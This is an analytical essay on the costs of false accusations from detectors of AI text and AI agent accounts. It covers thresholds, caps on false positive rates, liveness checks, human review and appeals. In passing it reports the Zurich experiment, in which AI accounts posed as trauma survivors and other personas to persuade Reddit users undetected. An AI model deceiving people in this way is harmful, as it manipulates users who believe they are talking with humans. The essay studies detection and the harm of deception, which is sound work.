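Under these assumptions, the average false flag costs $336 and the total is about $226,000. Only three or four students face a delayed degree or expulsion, but they bear just over half of the harm. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption varies and the others stay fixed:

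| Assumption | Range | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false flags that teachers pursue | 2% to 100% | $23,000 to $1.1 million |
| False positive rate | 0.1% to 1.5% | $23,000 to $340,000 |
| Cost of a delayed degree or expulsion | $10,000 to $200,000 | $132,000 to $581,000 |
| Loss from findings that appeals restore | all to none | $73,000 to $292,000 |
| Base rate | 30% to 1% | $176,000 to $249,000 |

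The result depends most on the share of flags that teachers pursue. That share could be very low at a university where teachers treat a flag as a reason to reread the essay, and close to 100% at one that refers every flag for investigation.

The base rate matters least, because most of the papers are human-written at both ends of the range.

The estimate leaves out two harms that could be large. The first comes from repeated flags, which may fall mostly on the same few students. Adelphi could have expelled Newby for a second finding, so these students may also face the harshest penalties.

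The second cost is the time people spend protecting themselves. If students spent ten extra minutes saving drafts and notes for each of the 67,500 human-written papers, that would take 11,250 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost $225,000, about as much as all the false accusations together. A more accurate detector would reduce this cost only if students trusted it.

### An estimate for a platform

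The platform from the earlier examples has a million accounts, 1% of them run by agents, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human users, or 9,900 people. Suppose the platform bans everyone the detector flags. Losing an account costs most people $50 in time and lost contacts, but 1% of users earn money through their accounts and lose $5,000. The average loss per wrongly banned person is about $100, and half of the total falls on the 99 people who lose income. If 60% of the wrongly banned users get their accounts back, and getting an account back reverses 80% of the loss, the remaining loss is about $512,000.

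The harm is much lower if the platform instead gives flagged users a selfie check. Suppose the check takes two minutes of a person's time, worth 50 cents, and the platform bans only the 2% of real people who fail it. With the same appeals, the total harm is about $15,000.

Changing the other assumptions while keeping the immediate ban gives:

| Assumption | Range | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% to 7% | $51,000 to $3.6 million |
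| Share of users who earn money through their account | 0% to 5% | $257,000 to $1.5 million |
| Share of innocent users who get their accounts back | 95% to 0% | $236,000 to $985,000 |
| Base rate | 10% to 0.1% | $466,000 to $517,000 |

The false positive rate has the largest effect on the total harm to falsely accused users, because published rates for behaviour and account detectors vary so widely. Whether a flag leads to a ban or a check has the next largest effect, changing the total about 34-fold. A platform can choose the consequence immediately, but it needs a better detector or a higher threshold to reduce its false positive rate.

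### Accusations that never come to light

The biggest unknown is how many false accusations stay hidden. Misconduct proceedings are confidential, and ACU would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused. Some innocent students probably accept a minor penalty because fighting it would take longer. Newby's professor told him that Adelphi's system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the finding again, which would leave an innocent student who stayed silent with the same record as one who had cheated.

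Challenging an accusation in court can also make it more public. A University of Michigan student who says the university wrongly disciplined her for using AI cannot sue under the name Jane Doe, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Other students may prefer to leave a false finding on a confidential record rather than be publicly named.

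The cases that become public therefore tend to involve serious consequences, good evidence and families who can pay a lawyer. They probably do much more harm on average than a typical false accusation, but their number is a poor guide to how many false accusations there are.

A university could measure its detector's false positive rate on coursework from before ChatGPT and record what teachers do with each flag. It could then estimate how many innocent students still have a finding against them, though it couldn't identify them. In the example above, its records would show that it cleared about 120 innocent students before any finding and that about seven others won an appeal. Another seven would still have a finding against them.

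## Where should the threshold sit, given what follows a flag?

The harsher the consequence of a flag, the stronger the evidence must be before anyone acts on it. When AI agents are rare, even a good detector catches only about one agent in 17 at a threshold strict enough to justify expulsion.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose an account's score implies a probability *q* that it is an AI agent. The platform can act against the account or let it pass. Acting harms a person with probability 1 − *q*, and passing misses an agent with probability *q*. Count the harm from one missed agent as 1 and the harm from wrongly acting against one person as *k*. The expected cost of acting is then *k*(1 − *q*), and the expected cost of passing is *q*. Acting is cheaper when:

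*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1, and the platform should act once the account is more likely to be an agent than a person. If acting against a person is 20 times as bad as missing an agent, the platform should wait until it is 95% sure the account is an agent.

In odds, the condition is that the odds of AI must exceed *k*. The odds after a score are the odds before it times the score's likelihood ratio, so the platform should act when:

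likelihood ratio > *k*(1 − π)/π

This likelihood ratio applies to a single score. At the threshold, it is lower than *s*/*f*, which averages over all scores above the threshold.

The rule comes from signal detection theory. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954 for electronic signals, and Green and Swets's 1966 textbook made it familiar to psychologists. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to screening blood for HIV and finding cracks in aircraft wings. Its version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, so *k* compares how much it matters to classify a human correctly with how much it matters to classify an AI correctly.

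The table applies the rule to a detector with a d′ of 3 at a base rate of 1%, assuming bell-shaped and equally wide distributions. The values of *k* are illustrative. The last column shows how much the rule reduces the total harm from both errors, compared with never flagging anyone:

| What follows a flag | *k* | Act if AI is at least this likely | Likelihood ratio needed | People flagged | Agents flagged | Harm avoided |
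|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 0.1 | 9% | 9.9 | 1.2% | 77% | 65% |
| Public label | 1 | 50% | 99 | 0.12% | 49% | 37% |
| Suspension | 20 | 95% | 1,980 | 0.003% | 15% | 10% |
| Expulsion | 100 | 99% | 9,900 | 0.00025% | 6% | 3% |

A platform with 10,000 agents and 990,000 people would give the quick check to about 7,700 agents and 11,700 people. At the expulsion threshold, it would remove about 590 agents and two or three people. The detector is almost useless as the only evidence for expulsion, because 94% of agents would stay and the total harm would hardly change.

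These thresholds are also much stricter than usual. Swets and colleagues report that the thresholds people use in practice mostly correspond to likelihood ratios between one-fifth and 5, while even the quick check in the table requires a ratio of 9.9.

A better detector or a higher base rate would increase the share of agents caught at the expulsion threshold. A detector would need a d′ of about 5.8 to catch 90% of them. One with a d′ of 3 would catch 22% if the base rate were 10%.

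### What counts towards *k*?

The last section estimated that a wrongful ban causes an average loss of about $100 before appeals, and that a selfie check takes 50 cents' worth of time. If a missed agent costs $5, dividing both figures by $5 gives the table's values of 20 for a suspension and 0.1 for a check.

But the cost of a check includes the harm to real people who fail it. If 2% of real people fail and lose their accounts, the average cost rises from 50 cents to $2.50 and *k* rises to 0.5. The platform should then send the check to about 0.25% of people instead of 1.2%. Some people will also leave rather than verify themselves. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes that this kind of friction deters real users as well as bots.

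The right threshold for a suspension also depends on what else the platform could do. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker with several possible actions can set several thresholds. Suppose a check prevents 80% of an agent's harm, while a suspension prevents all of it. The platform should check accounts that are at least 11% likely to be agents, and suspend only those that are at least 99% likely to be. The suspension threshold would be 95% if the check weren't available. It is higher with the check because suspending an agent prevents only the remaining 20% of the harm, while the risk to an innocent user is nearly the same. At the higher threshold, the detector's output alone would justify suspending only 6% of agents.

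### The borderline case and the average flag

The rule applies to accounts that score just high enough to be flagged. Most flagged accounts score higher, so they are more likely to be agents. At the label threshold, an account that is only just flagged has a 50% chance of being an agent, while 80% of all flagged accounts are agents. At the quick-check threshold, the figures are 9% and 40%.

A platform could easily confuse the two by deciding that a suspension requires 95% certainty and then lowering the threshold until only 95% of its flags are correct. On the million accounts, this would suspend about 2,570 agents and 128 people, instead of 1,510 agents and 28 people. Only 91% of the additional suspensions would be correct. With a *k* of 20, suspending the 100 extra people would do about twice as much harm as suspending the 1,060 extra agents would prevent.

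### Can anyone measure such low error rates?

To show that a detector meets the suspension threshold's false positive rate, the rule of three requires testing it on about 108,000 people without it flagging any of them. The expulsion threshold would require testing 1.2 million people the same way.

Most tests are much smaller. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) calls a near-zero false positive rate essential because falsely accusing a writer is far worse than missing AI text. It tests 9,687 human documents, which can at best show that the rate is below about 0.03%, ten times the limit for a suspension. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a commercial detector flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, so its true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.0005% to 0.11%. The lowest rate in that range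 would easily meet the limit for a suspension, but the highest would barely meet the limit for a public label.

In a larger test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Pangram 4 a random sample of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text was AI-written. It flagged two, a rate of 0.01%, with a plausible range from 0.001% to 0.04%. The result is consistent with the company's claim of 0.0041% and low enough for a public label, but it does not establish a rate low enough for a suspension.

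The bell curve also makes extreme scores look more trustworthy than they probably are. Suppose one person in 1,000 behaves exactly like an agent, as some keyboard users might. Then no score can be more than 1,000 times as likely for an agent as for a randomly chosen person. At a base rate of 1%, even the highest score would leave at least a 9% chance that the account belongs to a person. A suspension requires that chance to be under 5%, so no score could justify one. A test on 1,000 people could miss this problem, because it might include nobody who behaves like an agent.

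Raising the threshold may also have little effect on what a real detector flags. Karr and colleagues varied Pangram's threshold on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. At thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of the unaltered abstracts and about 80% of those lightly edited by AI. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%, but it still flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts.

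Conferences face this problem when they let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) considers giving reviewers the benefit of the doubt by treating a "mixed" verdict as human. Even then, the detectors labelled so many polished reviews as AI that enforcing the rule would punish too many reviewers who had followed it. Polished and generated reviews can get the same score, so such a conference needs evidence of how the reviewer worked.

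### Capping the false positive rate

Many institutions would rather not estimate *k*. They could instead set a limit on the false positive rate and catch as many agents as possible within that limit. Swets and colleagues list this as a simpler goal when a decision maker can say what rate is intolerable. Jabarian and Imas call the limit a "policy cap" and use it to compare detectors whose scores mean different things.

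A cap on the false positive rate still implies a value of *k*, the harm of a false accusation relative to that of a missed agent. Jabarian and Imas call a cap of 0.5% stringent. With a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 1%, that cap is the best choice only if a false accusation is a quarter as bad as a missed agent. If 29% of cases are AI, as in the admissions essays, the same cap implies that a false accusation is ten times as bad. A school that adopts a cap because it sounds strict may therefore be much more tolerant of false accusations than it intends.

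The strongest argument for a cap is that it treats honest people the same whatever others do. Under the cost rule, the expulsion threshold would flag 0.00025% of honest people at a base rate of 1%, but 0.04% at a base rate of 29%. An honest student would be about 170 times as likely to be flagged because more of the other students cheat. Adjusting the threshold this way reduces total harm, but the student could reasonably call it unfair.

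A cap also gives outsiders something to check. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) want academic conferences and journals to state, before they see any cases, what rate of false accusations they will tolerate, because they think nobody can choose the number honestly afterwards. They also want the limit to depend on what follows a flag. A loosely tested detector may be acceptable for deciding which papers to read first, but a conference that rejects papers because of a flag should be able to state the detector's error rate and the assumptions behind it.

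A cap on the false positive rate protects people only if it holds for the texts being tested. Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds of two freely available detectors to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, one of the detectors, an open model from Pangram, flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused some of them.

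Very low caps on the false positive rate are also hard to test. Jabarian and Imas applied a cap of 0.01% to their 1,992 human passages and found that Pangram still missed only about 1% of AI text from most models. But with so few passages, a detector meets the cap only if it flags none of them, and its true false positive rate could still be 15 times the cap.

### Youden's index

Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate (*s* − *f*). Jabarian and Imas used it for their comparison of genres. The index is highest where the human and AI curves cross, so the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 1. With a d′ of 3, a detector at this threshold flags 93% of agents and 6.7% of people, or 9,300 agents and 66,000 people among the million accounts.

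*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* says that the index gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, and that this rarely suits real needs. Because the equal weights apply to the error rates, a single false accusation and a single missed agent usually count differently. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index implies a cost ratio that depends on the base rate. In the notation used here, that ratio is *k* = π/(1 − π). At a base rate of 1%, one missed agent counts as much as 99 false accusations. At a base rate of 75%, one false accusation counts as much as three missed agents.

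Smits still considers the index suitable for rare-disease screening when a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. An online equivalent would be a check that barely inconveniences a real user.

### Standards of proof and Blackstone's ratio

Courts have long required more certainty when the consequences are more serious. In most civil cases, the claim has to be more likely true than false, which corresponds to a *k* of 1. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to give this standard a number, but a 95% threshold would correspond to a *k* of 19.

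Many universities use the civil standard for misconduct even when the penalty may be expulsion. If an expulsion has a *k* of 100, applying the civil standard to a detector's score would flag nearly 500 times as many innocent people as the cost rule allows.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this compares how bad the two errors are, *k* is 10, and the platform needs to be 91% sure. Some people instead read it as a target for how often each error happens, with ten guilty people escaping for every innocent person punished. With the detector in the table, that would correspond to a *k* of only about 1.9. The two readings lead to quite different thresholds:

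| Rule | Implied *k* | People flagged | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's index | 0.01 | 6.7% | 93% |
| Cap of 1% | 0.12 | 1% | 75% |
| Cap of 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 66% |
| More likely than not | 1 | 0.12% | 49% |
| Blackstone, as a ratio of errors | 1.9 | 0.06% | 41% |
| Cap of 0.01% | 8 | 0.01% | 24% |
| Blackstone, as a ratio of costs | 10 | 0.007% | 21% |

Legal standards also expose a problem with the cost rule when AI is common. In a survey where 80% of answers are AI-assisted, a *k* of 1 requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.25. Under the rule, the researcher should reject a worker's answer even if its score is three times as likely for a human as for an AI. Legal theorists call this the problem of naked statistical evidence, and many think it is wrong to punish someone mainly because of what other people do. An institution that agrees could also require that the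 evidence about the individual point towards AI.

### What missed agents cost

Concern about false accusations can make a strict threshold look free, but missed agents harm people too.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. Users post an opinion there and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 replies to a post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of 10 to 180 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment.

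For some posts, a model first guessed the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Replies personalised with these guesses won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without personal information and 9% for replies from a model trained on successful comments. Human comments won one about 3% of the time. That average includes people who made little effort, but the personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful users.

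404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes comments in which the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the researchers' draft, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments.

Reddit's automated spam filters did better than its users. 404 Media reported that the filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts (62%). The other 13 kept posting, and the hidden accounts may have persuaded people before the filters caught them.

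The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about four deltas per account. A *k* of 20 for a suspension would therefore mean that wrongly suspending one user is as bad as letting machines posing as people change 80 minds. Readers will disagree about whether that ratio is too high or too low, but it is easier to discuss than an abstract threshold.

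Some of the harm came from the deception itself. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

Digg, a site where users vote on links, shows what many missed agents might do together. It relaunched to compete with Reddit, but in March 2026 it shut the new site and cut its staff to a small team. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers noticed within hours of the launch that links from Digg still carried weight with Google. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "None of it was enough." He argued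 that a community site depends on votes people can trust.

Bots were probably not the only cause of Digg's failure. Mezzell also blamed the pull of established platforms, and Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reported that Digg had failed to find a market in competition with them. A company that fails also has a reason to blame something outside its control. Digg did not publish its detectors' error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold would have saved it or just banned more of its users.

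Digg's experience suggests that *k* is not constant. One fake vote does little damage, but thousands can make every vote worthless. Suppose each agent on the million-account platform votes 20 times as often as a person. If the platform acts only at the suspension threshold, the remaining 8,500 agents cast 15% of the votes. If it blocks everyone flagged at the quick-check threshold until they pass the check, and no agent can pass, the remaining 2,300 agents cast about 4%. If users stop trusting the votes when the agents' share is somewhere between 4% and 15%, each missed agent near that point costs far more than $5, and the threshold should be lower.

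### Can the costs be compared at all?

The rule needs only a ratio between the two harms, so it can be used even if a ruined degree and a page of spam have no common unit. Smits points out that any cut-off is the best one for some ratio, so every threshold implies a ratio whether or not anybody has thought about it. People who refuse to choose one leave the choice to whoever set the detector's default.

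People can also set the ratio without putting a value on either error, by saying how likely something must be before they would act. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to a substance used in the definitive test. Many doctors said they would start treatment if the chance of a clot was as low as 5% to 10%, which implies that they considered a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Similarly, if a dean said the university must be 99% sure before it expels a student, *k* would be 99.

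The estimate of *k* can be rough. Suppose the true *k* is 10 and the platform uses the detector in the table. Using 5 or 20 instead would raise the total harm by only 2% to 4%. Using 100 would raise it by 10%, but using 1 would double it. A platform that is unsure about *k* should therefore err toward a strict threshold, at least when agents are rare and each does a fixed amount of harm.

A deeper version of the objection is that punishing an innocent person violates their rights, and no amount of prevented spam can make up for that. This is a good argument against expelling someone on a score alone. But it doesn't justify requiring a false positive rate of zero, because any institution that punishes people will sometimes punish the wrong one. People who hold this view still have to say how much risk is acceptable, and setting a very low cap is a natural way to do so.

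### Does a strict threshold invite more agents?

The rule takes the base rate as given, but people who run agents may respond to the threshold. If a fake account costs $1 to set up and earns $3 unless the platform catches it first, running such accounts is profitable on average as long as the platform catches fewer than two-thirds of them. A suspension threshold that catches 15% would therefore not deter their operators.

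Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a person's chance of being punished. That increase is *s* − *f*, which is Youden's index, so for a fixed penalty, the threshold with the highest index deters most. This is the best argument for choosing the threshold this way, but at a 1% base rate the platform would punish 66,000 innocent people.

Harsher penalties can also deter people, but the cost rule weakens their effect by raising the threshold. In the table, an expulsion is five times as severe as a suspension, but the detector catches only 6% of agents instead of 15%, so an agent's expected penalty only about doubles. Losing an account hardly penalizes someone who can open a new one in a minute.

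If agents become more common, the rule lets the platform catch a larger share of them. When the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, the likelihood ratio needed for a suspension falls from 1,980 to 180, and the detector catches 41% of agents instead of 15%. But the platform has to notice the rise and lower the threshold.

A lower threshold may also deter students from polishing openly where the rules allow it, but it would barely affect those who disguise AI-written work. The detectors in Karr and colleagues' test hardly ever flagged such disguised work. Nobody has yet measured how much detection thresholds deter people, and Jabarian and Imas leave the game theory to later work.

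### Who chooses *k*?

The people who set a threshold rarely suffer from its false positives. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that a vendor, an institution or an individual user usually picks the threshold, with no stated connection to the rule being enforced. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) describes the same problem in health care, where decision makers often cannot or will not say how they weigh misses against false alarms, or do not know, and their choice may not match the values of the people affected.

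The bias can be large. Suppose a wrongful expulsion has a *k* of 100 but the university bears only 1% of the loss. If it considered only its own share, it would use a *k* of 1 and expel one honest student in 800 instead of one in 400,000.

The bias can also go the other way, toward a high threshold. The users the Zurich accounts deceived had no say in how strict Reddit's filters were. A platform that earns money from activity may not mind if some of it is fake. It may also prefer a high threshold because suspended users complain, while deceived users don't know they were deceived.

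Publishing the threshold in advance would let both groups object to it. Students are well placed to help a university choose it, because an honest student both risks a false accusation and competes with classmates who cheat.

Compensation would give a platform a direct reason to consider its users' losses. If it paid $100 to each person it wrongly suspended, it would pay about $2,800 per million accounts at the suspension threshold and $120,000 at the label threshold. It would pay less in practice, because some innocent people would never be able to prove they were human.

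## How much do second checks, human review and appeals help?

A second check can raise the share of restrictions that are correct from 48% to 97%, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector that raised the flag. Human review can be unreliable because people are often bad at telling AI from humans and tend to follow a machine's suggestion. Appeals help only the users who file them.

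### What Reddit and X ask for

Reddit announced its checks in March 2026 and X followed in October. Both companies ask a flagged account to show that a person is there.

Reddit asks accounts to verify that they are human if they show signs of automated posting or other bot-like behaviour. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said these prompts would be "rare", and that Reddit may restrict an account that does not pass, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. X says it prompts accounts that show "unusual or automated-looking activity", as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

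The two companies accept different proofs:

| Proof | Reddit | X | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID or Touch ID | yes | yes | a person enrolled on the device was there |
| Passkey | yes | – | somebody unlocked a device |
| Selfie video | – | yes | a live face was in front of the camera |
| Waving a hand at the camera | – | planned | a live hand was in front of the camera |
| World ID | under consideration | – | the holder once enrolled as a unique person |
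| Government ID | only where the law requires it | – | the holder's legal identity |

A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. Its owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. PPC Land points out that Reddit could not tell from a passkey whether one person was verifying many accounts.

Neither company seems to have published how many flagged users pass. Reddit's systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), but that count doesn't measure how many people Reddit's detectors wrongly flag.

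### Two stages in numbers

In the example of a platform with a million accounts, the detector flagged 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. Suppose the platform gives all of them a liveness check, which 98% of the people and 30% of the agents pass. Then 6,300 agents and 198 people fail. If the platform restricts only the accounts that fail, 97% of its restrictions are correct.

The same result follows from the odds. Among flagged accounts, there are 10 agents for every 11 people. An agent is 35 times as likely as a person to fail the check (70% versus 2%), so among those that fail there are about 32 agents for every person.

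The check also interrupts 9,702 people who then pass, which takes them 323 hours in total if each check lasts two minutes. It wrongly clears 2,700 agents, and the detector had already missed another 1,000, so 3,700 of the original 10,000 agents remain. Agents make up 22% of the flagged accounts that pass, so a pass does not prove that a person runs the account.

The two stages together restrict 0.02% of people and 63% of agents. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, raising its threshold until it flags 0.02% of people would catch 53% of agents. The second check therefore catches more agents than a higher threshold would for the same number of wrongful restrictions, and the platform doesn't have to trust the detector's most extreme scores.

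When agents are rarer, even two stages may not be enough:

| Base rate | Flags that are correct | Restrictions that are correct after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 24% |

These figures assume that everyone takes the check, but some people will ignore the prompt or refuse to scan their face. PPC Land reports that several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made any form of ID verification mandatory. If 10% of the flagged people didn't take the check and the platform restricted them too, it would restrict 1,168 people instead of 198, and 84% of its restrictions would be correct.

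Publishing the pass rate would help outsiders, but they would also need to know how often agents pass. In the example, 34% of flagged accounts fail. With that failure rate, 48% of the flags were correct if 30% of agents pass, and 85% if 60% of agents pass.

### The two tests have to fail for different reasons

The 97% figure assumes that people the detector wrongly flags are no more likely than anyone else to fail the liveness check. This may not be true. For example, a detector may flag a blind person for navigating by keyboard, who may then struggle to keep their face in frame for a selfie video. Suppose a tenth of the wrongly flagged people have such trouble, and half of that tenth fail the check. The platform would then restrict 673 people, nearly three-quarters of them from that tenth.

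Retries help only people who failed by chance. Google also uses a selfie video to confirm that a user is a real person, and someone who fails twice must wait 30 days to try again, according to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*. If 1% of the 9,900 wrongly flagged people could never pass, about 100 would stay locked out however often they tried.

A different kind of check would help these people more than another attempt at the same one. Che notes that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, lets people prove their identity in person. X's planned hand wave could help users whose faces the camera rejects. But each extra option gives agents another way through. If an agent had a 20% chance of faking the selfie and an independent 15% chance of faking the wave, it would pass at least one 32% of the time.

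The agents' pass rate also depends on who runs them. Someone who lets an agent post on their own account can pick up the phone and pass the check in seconds, while someone with 10,000 fake accounts would have to do this 10,000 times or automate it. The check should therefore work best against bulk operators. If all agents passed as often as people do, only 48% of restrictions would be correct, the same as with no second check.

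A second text classifier adds less than a liveness check because it reads the same words as the first. Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and the first classifier flags 90 of those along with 99 human essays. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the AI essays and about one human essay, so 99% of the confirmed flags would be correct. But if both classifiers react to the same plain, predictable prose, the second might confirm 95% of the correct flags and half of the false ones. It would then confirm about 86 AI essays and 50 human ones, and only 63% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

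There is good evidence that text classifiers share errors. All seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' 2023 study wrongly flagged the same 18 essays by English learners. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most three of the same essays. Newer detectors make far fewer errors, but a school would have to test two detectors on the same texts to know how many errors they share.

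### Can people tell who is an AI?

Human review often follows an automated flag. It would be a strong safeguard if reviewers could recognise human users.

*Duped by Bots* (Kenny, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2022) tested how well members of the public could identify bots on Twitter. Participants judged whether each of 50 profiles belonged to a human or a bot. Signal detection analysis showed that they had a modest ability to tell the two apart (d′) and leaned towards answering "human", which protects real people but misses more bots. Participants who reported more social media experience did worse, so heavy use is not a good qualification for a reviewer. However, the study used labels agreed on by two machine-learning models as the correct answers, so some of the participants' apparent mistakes may have been the models' mistakes.

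Conversation gives people more evidence, but they still often mistake humans for AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, so they mistook a third of the real people for machines. If reviewers were this accurate on the platform's 18,900 flagged accounts, they would restrict about 4,100 agents and 3,300 people. The restrictions would be correct 56% of the time, slightly more than the 48% of flags that were correct before the review.

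Jones and Bergen's next experiment, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), put a person and a model side by side and asked the judge to pick the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it 73% of the time, so they mistook the real person for the machine just as often. Without those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. A reviewer's accuracy therefore depends on how hard the agent's operator has tried to disguise it.

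Children did better in *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of three to five middle-school pupils played a chat game against an equal number of AI players, each imitating one of the pupils. After every 100-second round of chat, the pupils voted on who was an AI. On the first day 79.3% of votes correctly named an AI, and on the second 86.7% did, although the AI players had more personal information by then. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without time pressure were right about 92% of the time.

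These percentages overstate how well the pupils could detect AI, because a pupil in a team of three who voted at random among the other five players would be right 60% of the time. Each pupil could also easily spot the AI that was pretending to be them. Relative to the 60% baseline, a vote against a player had a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 on the first day and 4.3 on the second. Votes this reliable would raise the share of correct flags on the platform from 48% to between 70% and 80%. The AI players ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The improvement between the two days was only marginally significant.

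The pupils improved by changing their questions. The share of chat messages that tested for something the AI could not know rose from 3% to 15%. For example, one pupil asked what colour the wall was. This works well for children sitting in the same room, but a platform's reviewer is not in the room with the user. Schumacher and colleagues also warn that the game made players suspicious, whereas people online usually assume they are talking to a human. A reviewer who sees only flagged accounts is probably more like the players.

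Some people are very good at recognising AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that five people who often use chatbots for writing, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles. A school could look for such readers among its staff and test them on old coursework. It should not assume that every teacher has this skill, since the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did little better than chance. Platform staff may also do better than the public because they can see logins, network addresses and other private data, but platforms rarely publish tests of their reviewers.

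### Reviewers miss rare cases and follow the machine

People who search for something rare often miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Agents are rare among random accounts, but in the example they make up 97% of accounts that have failed a liveness test. A reviewer who checks these accounts may overlook an innocent person after confirming 30 bans in a row.

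Human review is less reliable if the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These were specialists working in their own field, and there is little reason to expect a moderator who is shown a percentage to resist its influence better.

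Suppose reviewers examine the 6,300 agents and 198 people who failed the liveness check. If they judge every case independently, they would clear 90% of the people and wrongly clear 20% of the agents, leaving 20 people wrongly restricted. If they instead accept the detector's verdict in half of the cases, 109 people remain wrongly restricted. The share of restrictions that are correct is above 98% either way, so it barely reflects this difference. A platform could measure how often its reviewers just agree with the detector by secretly adding accounts it knows to be human to the queue.

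Reviewing all 18,900 flags at ten minutes each would also take 3,150 hours, compared with 1,083 hours for only the accounts that failed the second check. Platforms therefore automate some decisions entirely. In its *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, X said that people review some of the content its models flag and that its systems act on the rest automatically. The report also describes an abuse detector that X trained on violations it had previously detected. If some of those were mistakes that nobody corrected, the model would have learned to repeat them.

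### Why the reversal rate is not the false positive rate

Platforms sometimes report what share of appeals succeed. That share depends at least as much on who appeals as on the detector's error rate, though readers may mistake it for that rate.

Suppose the platform skips the second check and bans all 18,900 flagged accounts. Its reviewers overturn 80% of wrongful bans and 20% of correct ones. The table compares two patterns of appeals against the same bans:

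| | Half of the people and 10% of the agents' operators appeal | 10% of the people and 40% of the operators appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeed | 71% | 33% |
| All bans that are reversed | 22% | 8% |
| People still banned after appeals | 5,940 | 9,108 |
| Bans that were wrong | 52% | 52% |
| Detector's false positive rate | 1% | 1% |

The second platform would look more accurate in a transparency report, even though it leaves over 3,000 more innocent people banned. A low reversal rate can mean that the bans were right, that innocent people gave up, or that reviewers rejected good appeals.

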